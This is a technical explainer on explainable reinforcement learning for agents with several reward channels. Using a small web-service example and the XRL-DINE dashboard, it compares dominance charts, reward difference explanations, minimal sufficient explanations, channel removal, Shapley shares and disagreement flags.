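Lowering one channel's baseline pushes that channel's share towards 100%, even though the agent's values and choice stay the same. In a relative dominance chart, one bad option is enough to do this.

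Suppose the web service's agent could also remove two servers at once. This would save money but make the site very slow, with channel values of 14.4 for satisfaction, 8.6 for revenue and −5.4 for costs. The total of 17.6 is far below the others, so the agent would never choose this action here. But including it lowers the baseline for satisfaction from 18.4 to 14.4. The relative value of satisfaction under Keep therefore rises from 1.6 to 5.6, and its share of the column rises from 57% to 82%, even though Keep's own channel values are unchanged and Keep still beats Add by 0.3.

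An extra action affects the shares only if it is the worst in some channel. Subtracting each channel's average instead of its minimum doesn't solve the problem, because almost any extra action changes an average. The table shows how the Keep column divides under several baselines.

| Baseline in each channel | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Keep's lead over Add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
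| Zero (absolute chart) | 87% | 39% | −26% | 0.3 |
| Worst of the three actions | 57% | 14% | 29% | 0.3 |
| Worst of the four actions | 82% | 6% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Average of the three actions | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Average of the four actions | 95% | 7% | −1% | 0.3 |

Costs account for a quarter of Keep's advantage when the baseline is the average of the three actions. Including the fourth action, removing two servers, in the average makes the contribution of costs slightly negative, because every other action looks expensive by comparison.

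If the baseline is each channel's best action, Keep's values all become negative, at −0.2 for satisfaction and −0.3 each for revenue and costs. On this chart, Keep has the smallest total shortfall of any action, and satisfaction is the smallest part of it. All of these charts rank the actions correctly.

The absolute chart also has a baseline, which is zero for every channel. Zero is the worst possible revenue but the best possible cost, and the service could reach zero cost only by running no servers. The raw values therefore make revenue look too favorable and count the whole cost of running the service against Keep, including costs the agent would have to pay under any action.

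Feature attribution has the same difficulty. Its methods divide a model's prediction among its inputs, much as a dominance chart divides an action's value among its channels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every additive method needs a reference point, or baseline, whether or not its users state one. They recommend reporting it with the result. Common choices are zero, the average input and a random sample from the training data. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites several experiments in which changing the baseline changed the attributions, one of which found zero to be unreliable.

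One of these baselines is not necessarily the correct one. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) concluded that different families of explanation methods address distinct questions and don't approximate a single true explanation. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic behaviour with three variables. Because they knew the system's equations, they could calculate what various kinds of explanation should look like, with separate references for methods that have a built-in baseline and methods that let the user choose one.

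Relative dominance measures each channel against a baseline that usually isn't an action the agent could take. In the original example, the baseline combines the satisfaction and revenue of Remove with the costs of Add. Satisfaction's 1.6 in the Keep column is an advantage over Remove, while the 0.8 for costs is an advantage over Add. The 57% share is therefore based on advantages over different alternatives. Add, the closest competitor to Keep, scores higher than Keep on satisfaction, so a channel can have the largest share without having determined the choice.

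### Illegal actions as a hidden baseline

In practice, an agent's list of actions may well include options as bad as removing two servers. Feit and colleagues added a fixed penalty to every reward channel to discourage their agent from illegal actions, which presumably include trying to reduce the optional content when it is already at zero. If such an action stays on the list, its penalty could set the baseline for the whole chart.

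Suppose the small web service has an illegal action that leaves the servers as they are and incurs a penalty of 2 in each channel. Its values are 2 lower than those of Keep: 18.0 for satisfaction, 7.0 for revenue and −8.0 for costs. Each is the lowest in its channel, so every channel in the Keep column has a relative value of exactly 2 and a share of one third. The column would look the same whatever the agent had learned about the three channels, as long as the illegal action was worst in all of them. With the weights of 4, 2 and 1 that Feit and colleagues used, and the penalty applied before weighting, the shares would be 57% for satisfaction, 29% for revenue and 14% for costs. An engineer could easily take these shares as evidence of the agent's priorities, although they only reproduce the weights.

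This is an inference from how the reward and the chart work, and the problem may not have affected the published charts. The agent had already reduced the optional content to zero before the time step that Feit and colleagues analyse, so at least one illegal action was probably on the list. But the effect depends on the size of the penalty and on which action was worst in each channel. Metzger and colleagues, describing the same application, mention only a penalty of 0.1 for any action that changes the system. Leaving illegal actions out of the minimum would avoid the problem.

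### Reading the columns

The difference in height between two columns is safe to read, but their ratio isn't, because adding an action can change it. With the original three actions, the Remove column is 39% as tall as the Keep column. Adding the fourth action raises this to 75% (5.1 against 6.8), although the difference is still 1.7. Feit and colleagues called one alternative "significantly worse" because its column was less than half as tall as that of the chosen action, but the difference in height would have been better evidence.

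Comparisons between time steps need similar care because the worst action in a channel can change from one state to the next, and so can its distance from the other actions. If satisfaction's share of the chosen column grows over an hour, the agent may have come to expect more from its choice, or one of the rejected actions may have become worse. A taller column also doesn't mean the service is doing better, since the relative chart leaves out the overall level. The absolute chart helps with both questions because its baseline stays at zero.

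Within one relative chart, a reader can compare actions by the heights of their columns, or compare them on a single channel by following its colour from column to column. Comparing the colours within one column shows only how far each channel is above its own worst case.

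## Which channel decided: comparing two actions and removing a channel

In the web service example, the agent predicted slightly more satisfaction from adding a server than from keeping the ones it had, so satisfaction can't be why it chose to keep them. Yet satisfaction makes up 57% of the Keep column in the relative chart, about twice the share of costs.

The choice depends on how the chosen action compares with its rivals. Satisfaction has a height of 1.6 in the Keep column and 1.8 in the Add column, so nearly all of it cancels. Costs have a height of 0.8 under Keep and zero under Add, which is a larger difference.

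Feit and colleagues noticed the same thing in their chart. Their agent had left the service unchanged, and they wrote that user satisfaction had the greatest influence on this choice because it was the largest coloured area in the column. Later they added that satisfaction alone was "not sufficient" to make the agent prefer this action to adding a server, and that the small contribution of running costs made the difference. These statements describe different properties. A channel is dominant if it has the largest share of the chosen action's column, as satisfaction does in the small web service. It is decisive if removing it from the total changes which action the agent chooses, as costs do in the same example.

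Keep is a compromise that ranks second in every channel, so explaining why the agent chose it requires comparing it with the alternatives. This makes Keep an exception to Saulières's claim that one can understand an agent's choice just by looking at the type of reward it seeks to maximize.

### Subtracting one action from another

A reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions channel by channel. Erwig and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Juozapaitis and colleagues built it into an interface in which the user picks a recorded state and any two actions. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the entry for channel $c$ is

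$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative entry is a reason for $a_2$. The entries add up to the difference between the two totals (if the channels have weights, the entries have to include them). For the web service, the two comparisons with Keep are:

| Channel | Keep minus Add | Keep minus Remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | −0.2 | +1.6 |
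| Revenue | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Costs | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.3 | +1.7 |

As with the gaps between columns in a dominance chart, neither the choice of baseline nor a terrible extra option changes these differences.

Each channel has opposite signs in the two comparisons. Costs explain why the agent didn't add a server, and satisfaction and revenue explain why it didn't remove one. So the explanation for why it kept its servers depends on which alternative is meant. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents, cites research in cognitive science and social psychology which found that people generally ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. It also cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition", under which a good answer names a cause that is present in the history of what happened and absent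 from the history of the alternative.

The runner-up is usually the natural action to compare with the chosen one, since the agent came closest to choosing it. But an engineer who had expected the agent to remove a server would learn more from comparing the chosen action with removing a server.

### The smallest set of reasons that suffices

An RDX with nine or ten channels can be a lot to read. In the fruit-collecting game of Erwig and colleagues, moving right had the highest value, but the comparison with moving up was unclear. The RDX has four entries in favour of up, which sum to 0.20, while the three largest entries in favour of right sum to 0.22. These three fruit locations are enough to show that right is better, so the reader can ignore right's remaining advantages. In the comparison with moving left, a single location with an advantage of 0.14 outweighs all of right's disadvantages,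 which sum to about 0.12.

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is a short list of this kind. Juozapaitis and colleagues split it into favourable reasons, MSX⁺, and unfavourable ones, MSX⁻. They first add up everything that counts against $a_1$:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

MSX⁺ is then the smallest set of channels whose advantages exceed $d$. Writing $C$ for the set of all channels and $|M|$ for the number of channels in a set $M$,

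$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

A greedy procedure finds this set by sorting the advantages from largest to smallest and adding them up until the sum passes $d$. No smaller set has a sum that passes $d$, because the $k$ largest advantages have the highest sum of any $k$ advantages. For the same reason, the procedure satisfies the paper's rule for ties, which is to choose the set with the larger sum.

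MSX⁻ contains the drawbacks that make every member of MSX⁺ necessary. To find it, one takes the smallest advantage out of MSX⁺ and adds up the rest:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of drawbacks that together exceed $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

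Suppose an action has advantages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three channels and drawbacks of 0.4 and 0.2 in two others. Then $d$ is 0.6. The largest advantage doesn't exceed this, but the two largest sum to 0.8, so they form MSX⁺. Removing the smaller of the two leaves 0.5. Neither drawback alone exceeds 0.5, so MSX⁻ contains both.

In the comparison of Keep with Add, $d$ is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Costs alone contribute 0.8, more than $d$, so MSX⁺ is costs. Removing costs from MSX⁺ leaves nothing, so $v$ is zero and either drawback alone exceeds it. The tie rule picks the larger drawback, so MSX⁻ is revenue. The agent kept its servers instead of adding one because the saving on costs outweighed what it would lose, mainly revenue. In the comparison of Keep with Remove, $d$ is 0.3, MSX⁺ is satisfaction and MSX⁻ is costs.

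If one action is better in every channel, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. When every channel is necessary, the MSX is as long as the RDX. Erwig and colleagues measured the length of their explanations for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy. With nine reward types, an explanation could have needed up to eight of them, but in the vast majority of cases one was enough. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small grid in which each fruit location has its own reward type, and a single nearby piece of fruit may often decide the choice there.

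Feit and colleagues suggested using the MSX when a dashboard has many channels, but they describe adding up the channels' action values until the sum exceeds the value of the best alternative. Taken literally, this means adding raw values instead of differences. For Keep, that selects satisfaction and revenue, whose sum of 29.0 exceeds Add's total of 22.7. But Add is better than Keep in both channels, so one has to subtract Add's values from Keep's before adding.

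An MSX gives one sufficient set of reasons, but there may be others. Here, Keep's advantage of 0.4 over Remove in revenue also exceeds the drawback of 0.3, and the procedure reports satisfaction only because Keep's advantage there is larger. Without satisfaction, Keep would still score 0.1 higher than Remove.

### A stricter forerunner

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation is older than its use with reward channels. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, required one explanation to prove that the recommended action was better than every alternative. They divided the expected reward into terms, each a reward multiplied by how often the agent expected to receive it. Their procedure includes the most useful terms first and assigns every omitted term the lowest possible reward. It stops when the total is higher than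 the value of the best alternative.

This rule would require a much larger explanation for the web service. If every omitted channel takes its value from its worst action, the sum must still exceed 22.7, the total for Add. Leaving out revenue gives 20.0 + 8.6 − 6.0 = 22.6, which is just too low. Leaving out costs gives 22.2, and leaving out satisfaction gives 21.4. The explanation therefore needs all three channels, whereas each of the two pairwise explanations needs only one in MSX⁺.

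The main reason for this difference, according to Erwig and colleagues, is that an action may beat different rivals for unrelated reasons, and the stricter rule has to include all of those reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues also object to the pessimism. The agent predicted a value for each omitted channel and based its choice on those values, so replacing them with the worst case sets a harder test than the agent faced.

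The stricter explanations were still short in practice. Khan and colleagues tested them on a system that recommends university courses and on one that helps people with dementia wash their hands. For course advice, one term was enough in 134 of 182 starting states, and two were enough in the rest. For handwashing, the explanations used two to six of 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course problem, the second-best action's value averaged 46% of the best action's when one term was enough and 81% when two were needed.

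Only the basic version of the older method needs a separate reward component for each state, a requirement that Erwig and colleagues also said limits the method to small problems. Khan and colleagues had a second version with only one term for each value of each reward variable, and it produced an explanation in about a second for the course problem, which has 117.4 million states. At first, this version lacked a comparison with a named alternative. Students who tried the system kept asking why one choice was better than another they preferred, so the researchers extended it to show the same terms for both.

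### Removing one channel

The easiest way to find the decisive channel is to leave each channel out of the totals in turn and see which action scores highest.

| Channel removed | Keep | Add | Remove | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | Keep |
| Satisfaction | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Keep |
| Revenue | 14.0 | 13.4 | 12.7 | Keep |
| Costs | 29.0 | 29.5 | 27.0 | Add |

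If we remove either satisfaction or revenue, the agent still keeps its servers, but if we remove costs, it adds one. Costs are therefore decisive, even though their share of the Keep column (29%) is smaller than that of satisfaction (57%), which isn't decisive.

There is a shortcut that needs only the RDX. Removing a channel makes the chosen action $a^*$ lose to another action $a'$ exactly when the channel's advantage is larger than the whole lead:

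$$\Delta_c(s,a^*,a') > Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a')$$

Against Add, the costs advantage of 0.8 exceeds the lead of 0.3, so removing that channel changes the choice. Against Remove, the satisfaction advantage of 1.6 is slightly less than the lead of 1.7, so the choice stays the same. Decisive channels are more likely in close decisions, where even a small advantage can exceed the lead. If the chosen action is the best in every channel, no channel is decisive.

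The test gives only a yes or a no, so it can hide how close a channel came to being decisive. Satisfaction missed by 0.1. A designer who wants a graded answer can lower a channel's weight gradually instead of removing it. In this example, the agent would switch to Add once the weight on costs fell below 0.625, while the weight on satisfaction could fall to zero without changing the choice.

The baseline problem doesn't affect removal, because adding a constant to a channel raises every action equally. The illegal action that gave each channel a third of the Keep column has no effect either, because Keep has a higher value than it in every channel. But the list of actions can still change the result. If the agent can also remove two servers at once, that action totals 3.2 without satisfaction (8.6 for revenue and −5.4 for costs), which is more than Keep's 3.0, so satisfaction becomes decisive.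 The extra action reveals a real effect of satisfaction, which stops the agent from making the site very slow to save money.

Removing one channel at a time can also fail to identify channels that matter, when either of two is enough to produce the same choice. Here, satisfaction or revenue alone is enough to keep the agent from removing a server. Dropping just one of these channels doesn't change the agent's choice, so neither is decisive. Dropping both leaves only costs, and the agent then removes a server. If the designer had combined the two into a single "benefits" channel, that channel would have been decisive.

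*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same weakness in explanations of language models. If two parts of a model play the same role in a prediction and only one is needed, removing one at a time gives both an importance of zero. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) analyses many explanation methods using cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. In those terms, removing one item measures only what it adds to the group of all the others. The alternative is to average its contribution over every possible group.

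### Shapley shares of a choice

The Shapley value is such an average. Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players, and let $v(M)$ be the result that a group $M$ of them can achieve. In the form given in *ReShap* (2026), with the players now standing for channels, the Shapley value of player $c$ is

$$\phi_c(v) = \sum_{M \subseteq N \setminus \{c\}} \frac{|M|!\,(n-|M|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(M \cup \{c\}) - v(M)\big]$$

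An equivalent description that is easier to work with is the change in the result when $c$ joins, averaged over all orders in which the players can join one at a time.

In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly applied Shapley values to what the agent observes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses them to measure how individual features of the environment influence an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. *ReShap* also divides a policy's decision among the features of the state. This requires an assumption about what the policy would do if it could see only some of the features, so the paper averages over states that share those features. Reward channels need no such assumption, because one can leave a channel out of the sum.

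To divide the choice of Keep among the three channels, let $v(M)$ be 1 if the agent would choose Keep when it adds up only the channels in $M$, and 0 otherwise. The agent would add a server if it counted only satisfaction, only revenue, or only those two together, and it would remove one if it counted only costs. It chooses Keep only when the total includes costs and at least one other channel.

The three channels can join in six orders. In four of these, costs join second or third and change the choice to Keep. In the other two, costs join first and the choice changes to Keep when the second channel joins, which is satisfaction in one order and revenue in the other. The Shapley shares are therefore 4/6 for costs and 1/6 each for satisfaction and revenue. Satisfaction and revenue now get some credit for preventing the removal of a server, and they get equal amounts even though satisfaction's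 part of the column is four times as tall as revenue's.

The same calculation is used to study voting, where the Shapley value is called the Shapley–Shubik index. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority, so all three have equal power despite their unequal weights. An example in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) matches the web service exactly. Three players have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. No proposal can pass without the first player, who needs the support of either of the other two. Costs are in the position of the player with 50 votes.

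The shares depend on how the calculation treats the case with no channels and on which actions are available. With no channels, every action has a total of zero, which the calculation above counts as not choosing Keep. If the agent instead picked one of the three actions at random, the shares would be 5/9 for costs and 1/18 for each of the others. They would add up to 2/3, the amount by which the channels raise the probability of Keep. If the agent could also remove two servers, revenue and costs without satisfaction would no longer lead it to choose Keep, so satisfaction and costs would get half each and revenue would get nothing.

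The number of groups doubles with each extra channel, but this is rarely a problem here. MacGlashan and colleagues split the reward of Lunar Lander into nine channels, which form 512 groups. For an agent with a small set of actions, checking each group takes only a few additions and a comparison, without running the neural network again.

Shapley values add nothing, however, if one applies them to the difference in value between two actions instead of to the choice. Suppose that $v(M)$ is the part of Keep's lead over Add that comes from the channels in $M$:

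$$v(M) = \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c \quad\Rightarrow\quad v(M \cup \{c\}) - v(M) = \Delta_c$$

Each channel changes the lead by the same amount whichever other channels are already included. The Shapley value averages these identical amounts, so it equals the RDX, with −0.2 for satisfaction, −0.3 for revenue and +0.8 for costs. Averaging over groups only matters when a channel's effect depends on which others are present. This happens with the choice of action, because the choice changes abruptly when one action's total overtakes the other's.

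### Influence on continuous actions

A robot that sets the torque on its joints has infinitely many actions, so we can't compare its choice with a short list of alternatives. Removing a channel will usually change the torques slightly rather than produce a clearly different action. MacGlashan and colleagues derived a measure of influence for this case in three steps.

The ideal measure would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without channel $c$:

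$$I^*_c(s) = \big\| \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg c}(s) \big\|_2$$

Here $\neg c$ means "without channel $c$", and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between two actions. Computing this would require training a new agent for every channel. The first approximation avoids that by keeping the present policy's channel values and changing only the current choice:

$$I^\pi_c(s) = \big\| \arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \arg\max_a Q^\pi_{\neg c}(s,a) \big\|_2, \qquad Q^\pi_{\neg c} = \sum_{k \neq c} w_k Q^\pi_k$$

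This is the continuous counterpart of the removal table above. But finding the best of infinitely many actions takes a lot of computation, and small errors in the learned values can move the answer a long way. The second approximation therefore takes one small step uphill from the agent's current action $\bar a$. The gradient $\nabla_{\bar a} Q$ points in the direction in which the value rises fastest and has a length equal to the steepness, so the step leads to $\bar a + \beta \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a)$, where $\beta$ is a small number. Taking this step with and without the channel and measuring the distance between the two end points gives

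$$I_c(s) = \beta\,\big\| \nabla_{\bar a} Q^\pi(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q^\pi_{\neg c}(s,\bar a) \big\|_2 = \beta\,|w_c|\,\big\| \nabla_{\bar a} Q^\pi_c(s,\bar a) \big\|_2$$

The second equality holds because the two totals differ only by the weighted value of channel $c$. A channel's influence is thus the steepness of its own value around the current action, multiplied by its weight. To compare channels, MacGlashan and colleagues divide by the sum, which gives the fractional influence:

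$$\hat I_c(s) = \frac{I_c(s)}{\sum_k I_k(s)}$$

The number $\beta$ cancels, and the fractions add up to 1. MacGlashan and colleagues note that an RDX or MSX could also work with their algorithm, but influence is easier to use with continuous actions and to average over many states. They plot influence over an episode or all of training to find faults in an agent's design.

They illustrate the measure with an invented agent whose action consists of two numbers, so each channel's value can be drawn as a surface over a plane. The first channel peaks away from the agent's action but has little influence, because the second channel outweighs it. The second has high influence, since without it the agent would move towards the first channel's peak. The third contributes a large value, but its surface is almost flat, so the agent receives most of that value whatever it does. Removing the third channel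 therefore hardly changes the direction of the step, although it could easily take up the largest area in an absolute dominance chart.

Some reward channels are level by construction. Designers often add a shaping reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a state is. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robots that handle objects, includes a proof that such rewards cancel over time. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and in the long run only the first survives:

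$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The state $s_0$ is the agent's current state, so the channel has the same value for every action. If $\Phi(s_0)$ were −30 in the web service, the channel would add 30 to all three columns of the absolute chart and become the largest coloured part of each. It would have zero height in the relative chart and in every RDX, and removing it could never change the choice.

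At a smooth peak of the total value, fractional influence is limited to at most one half for any channel. The gradient is zero there, so the channels' weighted gradients cancel, and none can be longer than all the others put together. Suppose that the web service could rent any amount of computing power and had found the best amount. A little more power would raise satisfaction by 3 and revenue by 1 per unit, and costs would take away 4. The fractional influences would be 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8. With only two channels, each would have exactly one half, however much one of them mattered to the agent overall. A fraction well above one half is a sign that the action isn't at such a peak, perhaps because the agent is still learning or because the best action lies at the edge of the permitted range.

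The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a channel pushes the action in the same direction as the others or against them. It is also local, and a channel that stops the agent from taking an entirely different action, as satisfaction does with removing two servers, may have only a gentle slope around the present action.

### The future that removal holds fixed

The practical tests above all reuse the channel values of the policy the agent has already learned. With costs removed from the web service's totals, the agent adds a server at this step. But the 20.2 for satisfaction under Add is still calculated for an agent that follows the old policy from the next step on, and that policy takes costs into account and may soon remove the extra server. An agent trained without costs would have no reason to remove it and might expect far more satisfaction from adding it. Removing a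 channel therefore shows whether the agent's decision would change if it ignored that channel for a single step.

In theory, a potential-based shaping reward has no effect under either kind of removal. *Robo-Dopamine* shows that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an agent that learned perfectly would behave the same with or without it. But real agents don't learn perfectly, and a reward that never decides a choice may be the reason the agent learned to choose well.

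Retraining can measure such effects. *FlowDPG* (2026) tests a robot on a sequence of stages that includes opening a case and handling a pod. The reward has one term for progress within a stage, another for completing a stage, and a bonus at the end. The researchers removed the first two terms, separately and together, and measured how much of the sequence each resulting policy covered. Coverage ended at 80% without the progress term and 76% without the stage term. Without both, it fell to 60% because the robot often skipped the pod and put the case straight down. With only the final bonus left, the reward didn't distinguish a closed case that the robot had yet to open from one it had already opened and closed again.

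## How disagreement between channels is detected

An RDX or a removal test explains a decision that someone has already picked out. Software that continually adjusts itself makes far more decisions than an engineer can examine, so Feit and colleagues gave XRL-DINE a rule for finding contested decisions, in which at least one channel assigns a clearly higher value to an action other than the one the agent chose.

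A channel's preferred action is the one with the highest value in that channel. At each step, XRL-DINE measures how unequal the values of the actions are within each channel. It flags the step for channel $c$ if

$$I_c(s) > \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_a Q_c(s,a) \neq a^*$$

where $I_c(s)$ is the inequality, $\rho$ is a threshold that the engineer can set, and $a^*$ is the action the agent chose. The condition on the right detects disagreement. The one on the left is meant to leave out channels for which all actions are about equally good.

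### From counting actions to comparing values

The inequality measure goes back to Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They searched an agent's history for "interestingness elements", which are situations that help people understand what the agent can and can't do. Some of these are states that the agent visits very often or very rarely. Others are states in which the agent is certain or uncertain about what to do. To find these, the researchers counted how often the agent took each action in a state and computed the evenness of the counts:

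$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a), \qquad p(a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ there, and $N$ is the number of actions. Actions the agent never took add nothing to the sum. Evenness is 1 if the agent took every action equally often and 0 if it always took the same one. An agent that took three actions 40, 35 and 25 times has an evenness of 0.98, and one that took them 98, 1 and 1 times has an evenness of 0.10.

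Sequeira and Gervasio tried this on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Their best agent had 33 situations of high certainty (evenness of at most 0.1) and 8 of high uncertainty (evenness of at least 0.85). Another agent, which lost 10,000 points for dying in the river instead of 200, had only 2 situations of high certainty and 14 of high uncertainty. It had learned to keep away from the river, so it was very uncertain about what to do on a log. High evenness here reveals a gap in the agent's learning, and the researchers suggested that an agent could ask a person for help in such situations.

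Counting actions no longer works once a greedy agent has finished learning, because the agent always takes the same action in a given state and the evenness is zero everywhere. In the small web service, the agent always chooses Keep over Add, whose value is only 0.3 lower, and the counts would be the same if the gap were much larger. Feit and colleagues therefore applied the formula to normalised action values instead of counts, an option that Sequeira and Gervasio had mentioned, and did this separately for each channel.

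### What the inequality measures

The evenness formula needs nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Action values meet neither condition, so they have to be converted first. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper by Metzger and colleagues specifies the conversion, and the choice makes a large difference. The table shows the inequality, $1-\xi$, for the small web service under two common methods. One subtracts the worst action's value in each channel and divides the results by their sum. The other, softmax, takes the exponential of each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

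| Channel | Preferred action | Inequality after subtracting the worst | Inequality with softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Add | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Revenue | Add | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Costs | Remove | 0.38 | 0.08 |

At XRL-DINE's default threshold of 0.3, the subtraction method would flag all three channels and softmax would flag none. With three actions, the subtraction method can't give less than 0.37, because the worst action always gets a share of zero. It also ignores scale, so it would give the same result if the satisfaction values were a hundred times closer together. Softmax depends on scale, so a channel measured in larger units passes the threshold more easily.

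Under either method, the inequality depends on all the actions, including ones that have nothing to do with the disagreement. Satisfaction's values are unequal mostly because Remove is so bad for it. Between Add, which it prefers, and Keep, which the agent chose, the difference is only 0.2. A more direct measure of disagreement is the channel's shortfall, the amount it loses because the agent didn't take its preferred action:

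$$\max_a Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,a^*)$$

The shortfalls are 0.2 for satisfaction and 0.3 each for revenue and costs. After any weighting, the shortfalls are in the same units as the totals, so an engineer can compare them directly with Keep's lead of 0.3 over Add.

Feit and colleagues measured how the threshold $\rho$ affects the number of flags by filtering one run of their agent at different values of $\rho$. The run covered 62,000 time steps and several traffic patterns. The share of flagged steps ranged from close to zero to 100%. Since a flag requires disagreement, a rate of 100% means that at every step some channel preferred an action that the agent didn't take. The threshold therefore determined almost entirely which steps were flagged.

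The researchers used the number of flags as a stand-in for the mental effort of reading them. They did not test whether the flags left at a high threshold mark the decisions engineers most need to see. The 2022 paper calls these flags more relevant, while Metzger and colleagues call them only "possibly more relevant".

### A surge of requests

These experiments use SWIM, a simulated web application that other researchers can use to test self-adaptive software. Its state includes the rate of requests, response times, the number of active servers, and whether a new server is still starting up. It also includes the "dimmer", which is the share of requests that the service answers with optional content such as recommendations. The agent can add a server, remove one, raise the dimmer, lower it, or do nothing, which the dashboard labels "No Adaptation".

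The reward gives satisfaction a weight of 4, revenue 2 and costs 1. Before weighting, revenue and costs are

$$R_{\text{revenue}} = \tau\lambda\,\big(d\,R_O + (1-d)\,R_M\big), \qquad R_{\text{costs}} = -\tau k n$$

In these formulas, $\tau$ is the length of a time step, $\lambda$ is the rate of requests, $d$ is the dimmer, $k$ is the price of running a server and $n$ is the number of servers. A request earns $R_O$ with optional content and $R_M$ without it. Every action except doing nothing also has a penalty of 0.1, which discourages the agent from constantly changing its settings.

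Feit and colleagues found the weights by experiment. Their main requirement was that no channel should dominate so much that the others had no influence on the agent's choices. The frequent disagreement thus results partly from how they designed the reward. They also aimed to stay close to the goals that SWIM's original designers had set.

The example begins at time step 22,575, after the agent's behaviour had first settled, and steps are numbered from there. At step 1 the service had ten servers and a dimmer of 0.1. Requests spiked briefly at step 2, then rose again between steps 4 and 6 and stayed high. By step 5 the agent had cut the number of servers to eight, and by step 7 it had lowered the dimmer to zero. It kept pages fast by dropping the optional content instead of paying for more servers. Satisfaction was high and stable from step 6 on, and costs were lower, but revenue fell. From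 step 7 to step 13 the agent did nothing.

From step 2 to step 13, the revenue channel preferred adding a server. In the second half of the example, the costs channel often preferred removing one. The researchers link this to a drop in requests, although they also write that the request rate stayed roughly at its higher level. At step 13, the revenue channel preferred adding a server and the costs channel preferred removing one, but the agent still did nothing. It added a server at the next step.

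At step 13, the agent chose to do nothing rather than add a server. Feit and colleagues noted that satisfaction made up the largest part of the chosen action's column, but the small contribution from costs put that action just ahead. The flags already showed which two actions the channels preferred, but finding what separated the agent's choice from its closest alternative required comparing their values.

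### What a channel's preferred action means

The revenue channel favored adding another server even though the formula for revenue includes neither servers nor delays. Feit and colleagues explain that an extra server would reduce the load on the others, so the agent could later earn more revenue by raising the dimmer again without making users wait.

The drQ learning rule calculates each channel's values on the assumption that, after one step, the agent goes back to choosing actions by their total value across channels. A channel's preferred action is therefore the best next step for that channel, given that the agent follows this joint policy from then on.

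An agent trained on revenue alone could raise the dimmer as far as possible and leave it there, because slow pages would not reduce its reward. It would have no reason to add a server. For the SWIM agent, raising the dimmer probably brings little extra revenue, because the joint policy is likely to lower it again to protect satisfaction. An extra server could let the dimmer stay up longer.

The same explanation fits the costs channel. An agent trained only on costs would remove servers until it reached the minimum, whatever the traffic, but the costs channel favored removal only at some steps. At the others, the joint policy might soon have added the server back, which would have cancelled most of the saving and incurred two penalties for changing the system. The threshold may also have hidden some steps where removal was only slightly better for costs.

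Laroche and colleagues compare the channels to advisers. HRA's are "egocentric", meaning that each estimates an action's value as if it will make all the later decisions itself, while drQ's are "empathic" and base their estimates on what the agent will actually do next. A disagreement flag therefore means something different under each rule. Metzger and colleagues, who use drQ, describe the preferred action as the one the channel would have chosen "in isolation". This is accurate if the channel controls only the current step, but not if it also controls every later one.

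A channel's preferred action also leaves out most of what the channel has learned. In the small web service, a vote among the channels would result in adding a server, and no channel would vote for Keep, even though Keep has the highest total. Russell and Zimdars saw an advantage in having each subagent report its values for all actions instead of recommending one. This also helps a person reading the dashboard, who can see from the values that Keep is almost as good for satisfaction as the best action.

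### The generated explanation

XRL-DINE also turns each flag into two sentences, written as if the agent were speaking. According to Metzger and colleagues, the first begins "To reach the goal", names the channel that disagrees, and continues "I should actually choose action", followed by that channel's preferred action. The second begins "However, it is currently more important to choose action", followed by the action the agent chose and then, as the goal, the channel that dominated the decision.

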